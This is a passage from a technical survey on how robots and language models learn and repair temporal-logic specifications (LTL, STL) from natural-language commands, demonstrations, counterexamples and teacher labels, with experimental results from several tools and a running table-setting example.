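| curve | avoid an obstacle | 0.0695 | 0.0003 |
| curve | visit two points | 0.1257 | 0.0228 |
| curve | stay within bounds | 0.0272 | 0.0002 |
| curve | stay below a speed limit | 0.0098 | 0.0090 |

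The paper says the constraint loss on the curves was almost completely minimised in all cases, but for the speed limit it fell by only 8%. Only a loss of exactly zero guarantees that a movement satisfies the formula. In practice, the added requirement is a strong preference that competes with the demonstration, so it is a poor way to enforce a safety rule.

Given the pouring advice, the robot held the cup steady for somewhat longer, as the researchers had expected. It also unexpectedly brought the cup close to the container sooner, after which the rule no longer applied. This happened because, at each step, the constraint loss for an if-then rule is the smaller of two numbers: how far the cup is from being close enough, and how far it is from being upright. Training can reduce either one. The faster approach was harmless with rubber ducks, but a teacher who says "don't tip the cup until you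 are close" probably doesn't want the robot to move faster.

The printed formula for this advice also seems to contain a mistake. Its "always" covers only the first half of the rule, so the formula means "if the cup is always far away, it is upright at the start". Any movement that reaches the container satisfies that. The loss of 0.0833 before training suggests that the program used the intended version, but the mistake shows that even experts can easily mistranslate a short sentence into logic.

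An added requirement should also hold when the objects are in new places. To encourage this, the program searches near each training example for object positions that make the robot break the rule, then trains on them. On 20 unseen layouts, this reduced the constraint loss for staying within bounds from 0.0022 to 0.0002, but made little difference to the loss for the speed limit. The search generates counterexamples from the formula, so the teacher does not have to supply any. The study did not test whether other people could give such advice.

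A teacher may also speak while the robot is working, and then the program has to decide when the new requirement starts to apply. Progression, which Roy and Huang use to compare formulas, can update the formula after each step. It takes the current formula and the step that has just happened, and returns what the rest of the run must satisfy. For ¬bowl U plate, placing the fork leaves the formula unchanged, placing the plate turns it into *true*, and placing the bowl turns it into *false*.

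Suppose the robot has already put down the bowl when the teacher says "plate first". If the requirement applies from the start of the run, the robot has already violated it and can't undo the violation. If it applies from now on, the robot only has to place a plate before it places another bowl. The teacher may instead mean "next time", and then the current run should continue as planned. Time bounds can be ambiguous in the same way. When someone edits an STL formula during a run, "within sixty seconds" could count from the start of the task or from the moment of the edit. The same ambiguity affects bounds in event-based STL, an extension in which events in the robot's surroundings can trigger requirements.

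### Editing part of a translation

Adding a clause can only make a formula stricter, so some corrections require deleting one. If the learner has the formula F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate) ∧ G ¬fork and the teacher says "forks are fine", the learner has to find the clause about forks and delete it. This is much easier if the learner has kept a record of which words produced which part of the formula.

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool in which a language model translates a sentence into LTL and lists the phrases it used, each with its own piece of formula. The user can add, change or delete entries in this list. The tool then sends the sentence and the edited list back to the model, which writes the whole formula again.

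One test sentence was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The tool returned G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. The writer meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires b now or at the next step. Changing the entry for "b must hold in the next two steps" to b ∨ X b was enough to fix the formula.

Five experts wrote 36 such sentences, choosing ones they thought would be difficult for a language model, and supplied the formulas they had in mind. At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous. With OpenAI's Codex as the language model, the tool translated 16 correctly at the first attempt. After at most three rounds of edits, the total rose to 31. The other five, including "Once a happened, b won't happen again," had to be translated by hand.

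The experiment used a 2022 version of Codex. A current model would probably translate more of the sentences correctly on the first try, but the ambiguous ones would still need clarification. Cosler and colleagues made the edits themselves and had the intended formulas to compare against, so the experiment shows that small edits can repair a translation, but not that someone who cannot read LTL would notice the mistake.

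The language model also rewrites the whole formula after each edit, so a change to one phrase can affect the translation of another. *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) presents SynthTL, a tool that avoids this by splitting a long specification into a tree of shorter phrases, each with a placeholder. "Plate before bowl, and no forks" becomes A ∧ B, where A stands for "plate before bowl" and B for "no forks". SynthTL translates A and B separately and substitutes the results mechanically, so an edit to B cannot change the translation of A.

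The tree also makes checking easier. If a specification has ten phrases, with two ways to split each and two translations for each split, there are about a million possible complete formulas. A person who checks the pieces has only about 40 to look at. Mendoza and colleagues used SynthTL on the specification of a communication protocol for computer chips. For one component, the person had to check 96 small translations, correct 18 formulas and redo 11 splits. The corrected formulas were, on average, 3% as large as the final one.

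Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, took a similar approach to 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems. When they asked GPT-4o to write the LTL formulas directly, it got 49 right. It had identified 98.5% of the basic facts, such as "the system is in navigation mode", so most of its mistakes were in how it combined them. Their system, Req2LTL, has the language model build a tree of conditions and timing words, then uses fixed rules to convert the tree into LTL. With GPT-4o, Req2LTL got 99 right without human help.

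Users can view the tree as a diagram and edit it. In an expert evaluation, they corrected all 13 remaining formulas "within 10 minutes", though the paper doesn't specify whether this means each or altogether. One requirement was that the system start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. Req2LTL had translated this with F, which allows any delay. Users fixed this by replacing F with X in the diagram.

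Choosing X is also an interpretation, because X requires the adjustment at the next step and the sentence doesn't define how long a step lasts. The engineers knew what the requirement meant and could record it in the diagram. A teacher who tells a robot to bring the plate "as soon as possible" would have to make the same decision. Ma and colleagues left out requirements with explicit times, such as "within 5 seconds", because LTL cannot express them.

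### Combining words with examples

When a teacher gives both a command and a demonstration, the system does not need a perfect translation of the command. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) applies this in LtlTalk, a system for instructing a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up coloured objects. The user types a command and shows the robot one way to carry it out.

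LtlTalk first turns the single demonstration into several labelled runs. It assumes that the user stopped as soon as the task was done, so it treats every shortened version of the demonstration as rejected. From "plate, then bowl", it would reject both "plate" alone and doing nothing. These rejections rule out the formula *true*, which ordinary demonstrations can never do. But if the user finished by adding an optional fork, LtlTalk would treat "plate, then bowl" as a failure and might infer that the fork was required.

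LtlTalk then uses the words of the command to choose among the formulas that fit these labels. It scores each proposition and operator by how closely its name, or a synonym, matches those words. A solver looks for short formulas that fit the labels and contain high-scoring symbols. LtlTalk keeps five of them, then generates a small grid and a short run on which the two best candidates disagree. The user accepts or rejects the run, and the process repeats until one candidate remains.

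The researchers wrote ten tasks with known target formulas and ran the system five times on each. It found the target in 38 of the 50 runs, with an average of 2.4 questions. Ten of the twelve failures came from two tasks whose formulas exceeded the size limit. They also tried removing parts of the method:

| Version of LtlTalk | Runs that found the target |
|---|---|
| complete | 38 of 50 |
| without the words | 9 of 50 |
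| without questions, taking the top candidate | 15 of 50 |
| without treating shortened demonstrations as failures | 16 of 50 |

Even this crude matching of words makes a large difference, because the system keeps only five candidates and the words largely determine which five. But the words did not prevent an error in one of the two larger tasks, "get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1)", where the numbers are grid positions. Even with a higher size limit, the system inferred that the robot had to collect the items in that order. The demonstration happened to follow that order, and nothing in the command ruled out an order requirement. A second demonstration solved the problem.

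LtlTalk also reuses what it learns. After a user teaches it "take one red item from (7,4)", it can interpret "take every triangle item from (4,0)". It does this by replacing parts of the command with general categories, such as colours and places. It sometimes generalizes too far. After another lesson, the system accepted "bring three yellow red from kitchen to bathroom" as a meaningful command.

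In *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022) use questions to fill in what a command leaves out. Their system, DialogueSTL, maps each verb phrase to a proposition and each connecting word to an operator, then lists the formulas it can build from them. For "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", it produces nine candidates with blanks for the missing details. It asks whether the two actions must happen in sequence, and a "yes" removes six candidates. Further questions fill in the blanks, such as how many seconds the robot has. If it cannot match a phrase to a proposition, it asks the user to rephrase. Finally, it picks a formula that fits the demonstrations.

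The researchers tested the system on machine-generated paraphrases of ten commands, with one or two demonstrations per command. It returned the exact target formula 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the command, after an average of one to three questions. A simple program with access to the target formula answered every question correctly, so the results do not show how well people would handle questions such as "In how many seconds, should the robot complete the task?"

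One of the target formulas also looks wrong. For "Turn on the lamp before picking up the purple cube", the system usually returned

F[0,10] (lampOn U[0,8] cubeHeld),

where *cubeHeld* means that the robot is holding the cube. Under the definition of "until" given earlier, this formula is true if the robot picks up the cube within ten seconds, even if the lamp is off throughout, because "until" requires nothing of its left side once its right side is true. (Some definitions of STL also require the left side at that moment, which would at least mean that the lamp has to be on.) The corresponding mistake at the table would be to write plate U bowl, which is true of a bowl on its own. This command counts as a 77% success, but the experiment measured agreement with the target formula, not with the command.

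A language model can also answer the learner's questions in place of the teacher. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L*LM*, give a language model a written description of a task. The learner finds two small automata that fit the labels so far, picks a sequence of events that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks the model whether that sequence is acceptable. The model can write out its reasoning but must end with "yes", "no" or "unsure". After "unsure", the learner asks about another sequence. The result is an automaton rather than an LTL formula, so a person can't correct it by editing a clause.

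In their running example, a robot must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. The person who wrote the description forgot a third rule, that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. In one demonstration, wind pushes the robot into water, and it detours to a drying tile. Because going directly would have been easier, a separate algorithm infers that the direct route is unacceptable and adds it as a rejected example. The researchers report that neither the description nor the demonstrations were enough on their own to consistently find the right automaton.

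They also report that letting the model answer "unsure" greatly improved the results. Without that option, the model often wrote that it did not know and then answered "yes" or "no" anyway. The learner treats each definite answer as a label. If the description mentions only plates and bowls and the model guesses that forks are unacceptable, the learner discards the teacher's rule, just as it would after a wrong label from a person.

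### Hints that rank and hints that restrict

Words can be used to prefer some formulas, as in LtlTalk, or to exclude some, as in a system that adds a clause. Roy and Huang compared the two approaches directly, using the learner that keeps a version space and queries the teacher about runs on which its candidates disagree. In their experiment, a hint is a requirement that every acceptable run should satisfy, though it need not describe the whole rule. The learner first asks what kind of problem there is and then, if the teacher can say more, which events are involved.

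At the table, the questions might produce these hints:

| Question | Teacher's answer | Hint | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is something required missing? | "There should be a bowl." | F bowl | yes |
| Do any events happen in the wrong order? | "The plate goes before the bowl." | ¬bowl U plate | yes |
| Does anything happen that should not happen? | "We don't need a fork." | G ¬fork | no |

The last hint is wrong because the teacher meant only that the fork was unnecessary. A run with a fork would still be acceptable.

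Suppose the learner has seen only the demonstration "plate, then bowl" and is choosing among three rules: F bowl, the teacher's rule, and a stricter rule that also forbids forks. If it ranks them using the wrong hint, it considers the strict rule first. The strict rule forbids "fork, plate, bowl" but the teacher's rule allows it, so the learner asks about that run. The teacher accepts it, and the learner discards the strict rule. The hint has changed the order of the questions but not the final answer.

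If the learner instead uses the hint to restrict its search, it considers only formulas that forbid forks, which leaves only the strict rule of the three. That rule fits the demonstration, and the learner has no other formula to compare it with, so it stops. Adding more formulas to the restricted set would not help. They would all reject every run with a fork, so the learner would never need to query one, even though such a query would have exposed the mistake.

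Roy and Huang's restricted search does expand, but only if no formula in the current set fits the labels. They tested both approaches on 20 formulas with arbitrary runs and on 16 formulas in simulated environments that allow only certain runs. The results for hints about the kind of problem were:

| Hint | Average labels, arbitrary runs | Targets found | Average labels, environments | Targets found |
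|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.2 | 100 of 100 | 12.5 | 80 of 80 |
| correct, used to rank | 16.0 | 100 of 100 | 12.4 | 80 of 80 |
| correct, used to restrict | 14.6 | 100 of 100 | 10.5 | 80 of 80 |
| wrong, used to rank | 15.7 | 100 of 100 | 12.6 | 80 of 80 |
| wrong, used to restrict | 13.7 | 74 of 100 | 8.8 | 43 of 80 |

Correct hints that restricted the search reduced the average number of labels by 10% with arbitrary runs and by 16% in the environments. These averages include an initial sample of ten runs, which hints cannot reduce. Excluding that sample, the average for arbitrary runs fell by about a quarter, from 6.2 to 4.6.

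Wrong hints that restricted the search reduced the number of labels even more, because the learner soon ran out of formulas to compare. A short conversation therefore doesn't show that the robot has understood. These hints lowered the success rate to 74% with arbitrary runs and 54% in the environments. More specific wrong hints, which named the events involved, lowered it to 58% with arbitrary runs.

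Roy and Huang illustrate the failure with the target G F a. On a nonempty finite run, this means that a is true at the last step. On an empty run, it is automatically true. The hint F a is wrong because it is false on the empty run, which the target accepts. The error is easy to miss because F a is true on every other run the target accepts. The learner searched only formulas consistent with the hint and returned F G a, which agrees with the target on every run except the empty one. This formula also fitted the labels the learner had collected, so the search never expanded.

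Roy and Huang count a trial as successful only if the final formula is equivalent to the target. Some of the failures in this experiment may therefore be harmless, since a robot that followed F G a would behave correctly whenever it acted. They also chose the more specific wrong hints to conflict with the target on as few short runs as possible. This makes each hint less misleading but also makes the mistake harder to discover, because a badly wrong hint would be more likely to contradict the initial labels and force the learner to widen its search.

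Whether restricting is worthwhile depends on how often hints are wrong. In this experiment, a computer program played the teacher, and Roy and Huang assumed that each answer was translated correctly into logic. But Req2LTL mistranslated about one requirement in nine. If the more specific hints were wrong that often, and wrong hints caused failures as often as they did here, about 5% of learning sessions would end with the wrong formula. For a robot that will use the formula every day, that risk seems too high in exchange for saving the teacher about two labels when a hint is correct.

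Using hints to rank candidate formulas is safer than using them to restrict the search, but it saves almost nothing if the learner still compares every candidate. Ranking helps more when the learner stops early. In the environments, a version that compared its current formula with only three rivals at a time found the target in 40 of 80 runs without hints, 64 with correct hints and 45 with wrong ones, so wrong hints did no harm there either. But a learner that ranks formulas and keeps only the top few, as LtlTalk does, is in effect restricting its search, and a misleading sentence could push the right formula off the list.

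A learner could also use the hint to restrict its search and then test the hint. If the teacher says "we don't need a fork", the learner would ask the teacher to judge one otherwise acceptable run that includes a fork. This check uses one of the roughly two labels that the hint saves, and in the table example it would reveal the misunderstanding immediately.

### When the robot asks for a change

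A robot can also start the conversation when its planner finds that no possible run satisfies the formula. For example, if all the plates are in the dishwasher, the robot cannot satisfy F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate), and the planner can establish this before the robot moves. The planner can also check the clauses separately and find that the bowl is achievable but the plate is not. The robot can then ask a specific question, such as "There is no clean plate. What should I do?"

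The teacher's answer determines whether and how the formula changes. Let *clean* be true at the first step if a clean plate is available.

| Answer | New formula |
|---|---|
| "Never mind plates, just put the bowl down." | F bowl |
| "Only use a plate if there's a clean one." | F bowl ∧ (clean → (¬bowl U plate)) |
| "A tray will do instead." | F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U (plate ∨ tray)) |
| "Wash one first." | no change |

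The second and third answers need propositions that the learner may not have, so the robot might first have to learn to recognise a clean plate or a tray. The teacher may mean the first answer only for tonight. If the robot deletes the clause permanently, it will omit the plate tomorrow as well, so it should ask how long the change should last.

SynthTL has a similar mechanism for hardware. After a person approves the translation, a model checker tests whether the complete formula holds for the chip design. If it does not, the tool identifies the small translations that contribute to the failure. The engineer then decides whether to change the formula, the English specification or the design. The robot's owner can likewise change the kitchen instead of the formula, for example by washing a plate.

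This kind of question reveals only requirements that the robot cannot meet. If the formula is too loose, the planner can easily find a run that satisfies it, so the robot has no reason to ask. A needless ban on forks will not trigger a question either, because the robot can always set the table without forks.

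## Can a language model revise a formula when shown a failing trace?

In nl2spec, a person repairs a bad translation by editing it. A program can do part of this repair in a loop. A language model proposes a formula, a checker or judge finds a trace on which the formula gives the wrong verdict, and the model writes a new formula with that trace in its prompt.

A language model's revisions can reflect what people usually want. If "plate, then bowl" is accepted and "bowl only" is rejected, a solver that looks for the smallest formula returns *plate*, while a language model is more likely to suggest that the plate goes before the bowl. But the solver's formula is guaranteed to fit every stored label, whereas the model's may fix the trace in the prompt and misclassify an earlier one. A program can quickly detect this by evaluating the new formula on all the stored traces, but this does not guarantee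 that the model will find a formula that passes.

A formula that passes may still be a poor repair. Suppose the learner holds F bowl and the teacher rejects "bowl only". The model could reply with

F bowl ∧ ¬(bowl ∧ ¬X true),

which forbids the run that consists of a bowl and nothing else. This fits both labels but still allows "fork, bowl". The model has overfitted to the trace it saw, patching one case without learning the rule. Exposing the patch takes a run that was not in the prompt and that the patch and the rule treat differently.

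### Using disagreements between candidates

*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates English requirements into LTLf and looks for mistakes without a teacher. In the experiments, two language models, each at two randomness settings, write four candidate formulas. The program converts the candidates into automata and computes, for each one, the runs that only it accepts and the runs that it rejects but at least one other accepts. It picks up to five short runs from each set, chosen to cover as many of the automaton's transitions as possible. A language model then judges whether each run fits the English requirement, and the program returns the verdicts and reasons to the models that wrote the formulas.

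With three candidates for the table rule and a judge that understands the teacher, one round might look like this:

| Candidate | Run that only it accepts | Runs that it rejects and another accepts | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| F bowl | bowl | none | stop accepting "bowl" |
| F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate) | none | bowl | no change |
| F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate) ∧ G ¬fork | none | bowl; fork, plate, bowl | start accepting "fork, plate, bowl" |

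Each generator also sees all the candidates, but not which model wrote each one. Saha and colleagues do this because a few traces may not determine a suitable repair. The generator that wrote F bowl learns only that "bowl" is wrong, so it could add the narrow exception above. If another candidate contains ¬bowl U plate, the generator can copy that general repair instead.

It could just as easily copy the ban on forks. If every candidate included the ban, they would no longer differ and the loop would stop. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because, in their tests, the models were much more likely to be right together than wrong together. The loop can also stop earlier, when at least three candidates need few changes and the most central one is close to another. The resulting formula therefore need not fit every verdict, unlike one from a solver.

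The researchers compared the system with the same models prompted once, using the same number of examples. The figures are the percentage of formulas equivalent to the benchmark's own:

| Test set | Prompted once | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| ConfoNL | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| SynthNL | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| SpecNL | 87.5 | 92.9 |
| LangNL | 89.7 | 94.1 |
| ConfoNL without ambiguous timing | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| SynthNL without ambiguous timing | 97.4 | 100.0 |

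The paper's abstract reports a gain of 8 to 18 points on unambiguous benchmarks over an earlier system, AdaRule, which scored 88.1 and 81.6 on the last two test sets. Prompting once already scores 93.4 and 97.4 on those sets, so most of the gain does not come from the loop. The loop adds at most 5.4 points on any test set, and some of that may come from having four candidates to choose from. It also had few disagreements to work with on ConfoNL, a set of short robot instructions, because all four candidates already agreed for 87% of the inputs.

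The candidates agreed much less often on Virginia's driving laws, where sections average 273 words. All four were equivalent for only 25% of the 108 sections tested. No reference formulas exist for these laws, so for each final formula the researchers took a shortest run that violated it and had human raters decide whether the run also broke the law. The raters judged that it did for 89 of 106 formulas (84%). This test can catch formulas that forbid too much, but it may well miss those that forbid too little.

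The most common problem was a missing proposition. One law lists several kinds of aggressive driving, such as speeding and tailgating, but the system reduced it to "never drive aggressively". Feedback on traces cannot fix this, because the traces do not distinguish speeding from tailgating either.

### How specific the feedback needs to be

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) varied the feedback while keeping the model and initial prompt the same. A language model translated 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic, then answered 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation. A solver checked whether each answer followed from the requirements. After a wrong answer, the model had up to five more attempts.

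| Feedback after a wrong answer | Correct at first | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| none | 32 | 36 (55.4%) |
| a generic rejection | 35 | 38 (58.5%) |
| the violated requirements | 30 | 52 (80.0%) |
| the violated requirements and a counterexample | 30 | 64 (98.5%) |

Telling the model only that it was wrong helped no more than saying nothing. The counterexample made a large difference, but it also revealed a lot about the correct answer. It was a machine state that satisfied all the requirements and contradicted the model's answer. If the requirements say that an alarm must sound and the model answers that it stays off, any such state has the alarm on, so the model can read off the correct value. The equivalent at the table would be rejecting "fork, bowl" and then demonstrating "fork, plate, bowl". A rejected trace alone contains much less information.

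The experiment also tested repair of answers rather than formulas. Its logic had no temporal operators, so Hall and Eiers had to approximate requirements such as "after 400 mL have been reinfused, the alarm shall activate" with conditions on the current state. The solver that supplied the counterexamples also scored the answers, so the 98.5% figure measures agreement with the translated requirements, which could be wrong.

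There is similar evidence for temporal formulas. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) have a program translate an STL formula back into English so that a user can say what is wrong with it. In one test, a language model played the user. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reached 76.0% accuracy when the simulated user explained the mistake and 50.0% when it only said that the formula was wrong. The much stronger Qwen3.8-Max reached 99.5% and 89.9%. Because the explanations were in words, this does not show how well a model can use a trace alone. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) also reports that success-or-failure feedback brings only a limited improvement for loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a program repeats a loop.

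### Did the model learn the rule or patch the cases?

*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (Dubray, 2026) tested repaired specifications on cases the models had not seen. These specifications were JavaScript programs describing how a system's state changes at each step. Dubray compared them with recordings of the real system, starting with a spinlock, which lets only one thread of a program use a resource at a time.

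Four Claude models each wrote a specification from the spinlock's source code. Each model then received a list of the recorded steps it had got wrong, with the real outcome and its own, and rewrote the specification once. The recording had 28 steps:

| Model | Steps correct before | Steps correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 28 |
| Fable 5 | 14 | 28 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 17 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 6 |

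A specification in which nothing ever changes would get six steps right, so Haiku's specification had captured nothing useful. Sonnet reached 28 when Dubray repeated the experiment, so we can conclude little from its result in any single run.

The 28 steps covered only eight distinct situations, few enough for a model to hard-code. Dubray therefore tested the repaired specifications on the ten situations missing from the recording, and they passed all ten. But the correct outcome in each was that nothing changed, so a program that hard-coded the eight recorded situations and otherwise did nothing would also have passed. Dubray acknowledges this and relies more on reading the repaired code, which contained no hard-coded cases and corrected the underlying mistake.

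Dubray also tested the models on Raft, a protocol that keeps records consistent across several computers. Each model wrote five specifications, which Dubray checked against 97 recorded steps and a set of safety conditions. None of the 20 passed every check at first, and six did after one round of repair. However, three of Sonnet's five rewrites fixed the mistakes shown in the prompt but broke much of what had worked before. One fell from 95 correct steps to 59, and the other two fell to 47. All five of Haiku's rewrites got 93 steps right and failed on the same four, even though the model had been given the correct outcomes.

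A loop that rechecked only the steps in its prompt would have counted Sonnet's rewrites as successes. Dubray could see what the rewrites broke because the recording was long. But a teacher may have labelled only five runs, and a rewrite could easily break something that none of them covers.

### Repairing one requirement at a time

One way to limit this damage is to tell the model which part of the specification to change. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriSpecGen, which splits an English description into separate requirements and prompts a model to write a clause for each. It also generates tests for each requirement and records which requirement each test belongs to. When the specification fails a test, VeriSpecGen looks up the requirement, prompts the model to repair the matching clause, and reruns all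 the tests. Once they pass, it prompts a model to write harder ones.

In the table-setting example, a trace in which only the bowl is placed could test the requirement that the plate comes before the bowl. If the formula wrongly accepted that trace, the error would show that the model should repair only the ordering clause.

The specifications in this study describe a program's valid inputs and correct outputs, without temporal operators. The researchers compared several versions on the same benchmark, with these percentages of correct specifications:

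| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| one attempt | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| the model criticises its own work | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| failed tests, without separate requirements | 73.8 | 20.9 |
| VeriSpecGen without the harder tests | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6 | 50.3 |

The weaker model did worse with only failed tests as feedback than with no feedback. Ye and colleagues conclude that failures confuse such a model unless the feedback identifies the requirement they concern. That is plausible, but the version in the third row also lacked the initial split into requirements, so the experiment does not show how much each part contributes.

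A repair in VeriSpecGen can change more than one clause, because the system only prompts the model to preserve the correct parts and relies on the tests to catch any damage. SynthTL instead replaces one piece of a formula mechanically.

VeriSpecGen can trace a failure to a requirement because it writes each test for a particular requirement. A teacher's rejection of "fork, bowl" doesn't identify the requirement that was broken, so the fault could be the fork or the missing plate. A robot could get a similar benefit by performing runs that each break only one clause of its current formula and asking the teacher to accept or reject each run.

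### Would this work with human corrections?

Human feedback might produce similar results because a teacher can supply the same kind of information. NeuroSTAR's judge labels runs as acceptable or unacceptable, as a teacher would. A teacher who says "the plate was missing" also gives the specific feedback that helped in these experiments.

Ye and Yin tested part of this with real users. Participants supplied 40 requirements, and seven models translated each into STL. Participants read the English restatement and accepted it or wrote a correction, for up to ten rounds. With the four strongest models, 154 of 160 sessions ended in acceptance, after an average of 0.3 to 1.2 corrections, depending on the model. With the three weakest, only 48 of 120 did. Acceptance means the restatement satisfied the participant, but the formula could still be wrong.

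Some language models could not use even a clear correction, whereas a solver has to account for every label. In one example, a small model had to translate an instruction with four constraints for a delivery robot. The user kept restating the missing constraints, but from the fourth round to the tenth the model returned the same formula, which still lacked three of them.

Human feedback is also less accurate than a solver's. Ye and Yin simulated a user who accepted 10% of bad formulas. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct results fell from 76.0% to 62.5%, although 92.0% of sessions appeared to succeed. Qwen3.8-Max lost only about two percentage points, because it rarely proposed a wrong formula.

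They did not test wrong rejections, which may do more harm once the formula is nearly correct and many of the teacher's stops are false alarms. Roy and Huang also leave human users and noisy labels to future work.

The models also had more information than a robot that learns from demonstrations. NeuroSTAR and VeriSpecGen start from an English description of the rule, and Dubray's models started from the system's source code. A failing trace could show where they had misinterpreted the description or code. If the teacher has only demonstrated "plate, then bowl", the model has no description to check and has to rely on its own assumptions about how people set tables.

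Automated judges can answer far more questions than a person would tolerate. NeuroSTAR can request up to 40 verdicts in one round, because it has four candidates and draws up to five runs from each of two sets per candidate, though some runs may repeat. Participants in Shah and colleagues' table-setting study judged three runs.

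## How many labelled executions are needed to reach the intended formula?

Because a person will label only a few runs, the robot has to choose them well. Roy and Huang's learner, which chooses the runs to be labelled, needs about 16 labels to identify a formula of two to seven symbols if every label is correct and the learner has a rough estimate of the formula's length. Checking the result can take many more labels. If the teacher only reacts to what the robot happens to do, the learner may never reach the right formula.

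### Judging runs and judging formulas

Angluin calls a question like "Was that run acceptable?" a membership query, and one like "Is F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate) ∧ G ¬fork exactly the rule you want?" an equivalence query. To answer this equivalence query correctly, the teacher has to notice that the formula wrongly forbids forks and reply with a run such as "fork, plate, bowl". Angluin doubted that experts in a field would answer equivalence queries correctly.

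Later experiments support that doubt. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether every plan that satisfied an STL specification would win a simple game of capture the flag. This is easier than an equivalence query, because a specification could be valid while forbidding many winning plans. Participants were right only 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

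Participants also tended to approve incorrect specifications, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A mistaken approval is the worst answer a learner can receive, because it ends the learning with the wrong formula. Familiarity with formal methods improved accuracy somewhat, but Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found in *Little Tricky Logic* that researchers as well as students misread LTL formulas.

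### Comparing a formula with its rivals

Roy and Huang's learner therefore asks for verdicts on runs, with hints as an optional extra. It starts with ten labelled runs and takes a smallest formula that fits them as its hypothesis. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick another formula from the version space, called the rival.
2. Search for a run on which the hypothesis and the rival disagree.
3. If there is none, the two are equivalent, so delete the rival without asking the teacher.
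4. Otherwise, ask the teacher to label the run and delete every formula that gives the wrong verdict on it. If this deletes the hypothesis, the rival replaces it.

The learner stops when no rival formulas remain. The search in step 2 extends runs one step at a time and uses progression to track what each formula still requires. It returns the first run it finds that satisfies one formula but not the other. Only finitely many combinations of remaining requirements can arise, so the search can check them all. If it does so and finds no such run, the two formulas are equivalent.

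Suppose the version space contains three candidates: F bowl, the teacher's rule, and the strict rule that also bans forks. F bowl and the teacher's rule classify "bowl only" differently. The teacher rejects that run, so the learner deletes F bowl and adopts the teacher's rule. The teacher's rule and the strict rule classify "fork, plate, bowl" differently. The teacher accepts that run, so the learner deletes the strict rule, leaving only the teacher's rule after two labels.

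In general, N candidates need at most N − 1 questions, if equivalent formulas count as one candidate. The hypothesis and the rival disagree about the run, so either answer from the teacher rules out one of them, and the learner deletes it along with its equivalents. Each question therefore removes at least one candidate, and correct labels never remove the teacher's rule. The bound assumes that the teacher's rule is among the candidates and that the search finds a disagreement whenever one exists.

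Angluin showed that for some sets of candidates, no method can guarantee doing better than ruling them out one at a time. Suppose the robot has five objects and each candidate requires one exact order. There are 120 orders, and any run satisfies at most one candidate, so the learner could get 119 "no" answers before it identifies the right order, whereas a single demonstration would have identified it.

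Usually, though, one label removes many candidates. Angluin described a strategy that removes at least half of them each time, so about log₂ N questions are enough. Each question is an equivalence query about the majority vote of the remaining candidates, which a lay teacher cannot answer. A learner that asks about runs can try to halve the candidates by choosing a run that about half of them accept. Roy and Huang tested a version that favours such runs, but it only reduced the average number of labels from 16.2 to 15.7.

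### Results with an error-free teacher

In the hint experiment, the learner found every target without hints when a program with access to the target formula supplied the labels. Including those for the initial executions, it used an average of 16.2 labels for arbitrary executions ("free traces") and 12.5 in the simulated environments (an office, a taxi service and two layouts with a locked door). Roy and Huang ran the learner five times on each of the 36 targets.

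For free traces, the number of labelled executions needed depended on the size of the target formula. The fourth column below is the base-2 logarithm of the third, which is how many times one would have to halve the list of formulas to leave just one.

| Size of target | Average labels (range) | Formulas generated | Halvings | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 (10–13) | 200 | 8 | 0.01 s |
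| 3 | 11.4 (10–13) | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 s |
| 5 | 15.7 (10–20) | 55,800 | 16 | 0.10 s |
| 6 | 18.6 (14–22) | 536,000 | 19 | 1.07 s |
| 7 | 20.9 (13–32) | 3,944,000 | 22 | 7.94 s |

For formulas of size five or more, the number of labels needed is close to the number of times the list of candidates must be halved to leave one. This is partly a coincidence, because the lists contain many equivalent formulas that labels don't need to distinguish. But it shows that the N − 1 bound can be far higher than the number of labels needed in practice. Above size five, each additional symbol requires two or three more labels from the teacher, while the computer has to generate seven to ten times as many formulas.

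The learner therefore runs out of time or memory long before the teacher tires of labelling executions. It searched for formulas up to one symbol larger than the target, so a target of size seven meant a limit of eight. When Roy and Huang raised the limit to nine, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. The SAT-based version needed only 0.6 GB, but it finished only two of eight runs within ten minutes, and none when the limit was ten. It had already found a correct formula in all 16 of these runs and spent the remaining time ruling out other encodings of formulas.

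The teacher's rule for the plate and bowl has six symbols, so this method can handle it. The rule in the 2020 user study, with five objects and three ordering clauses, has 26 symbols if written the same way. Shah and colleagues could learn it because their template allows only certain kinds of clause.

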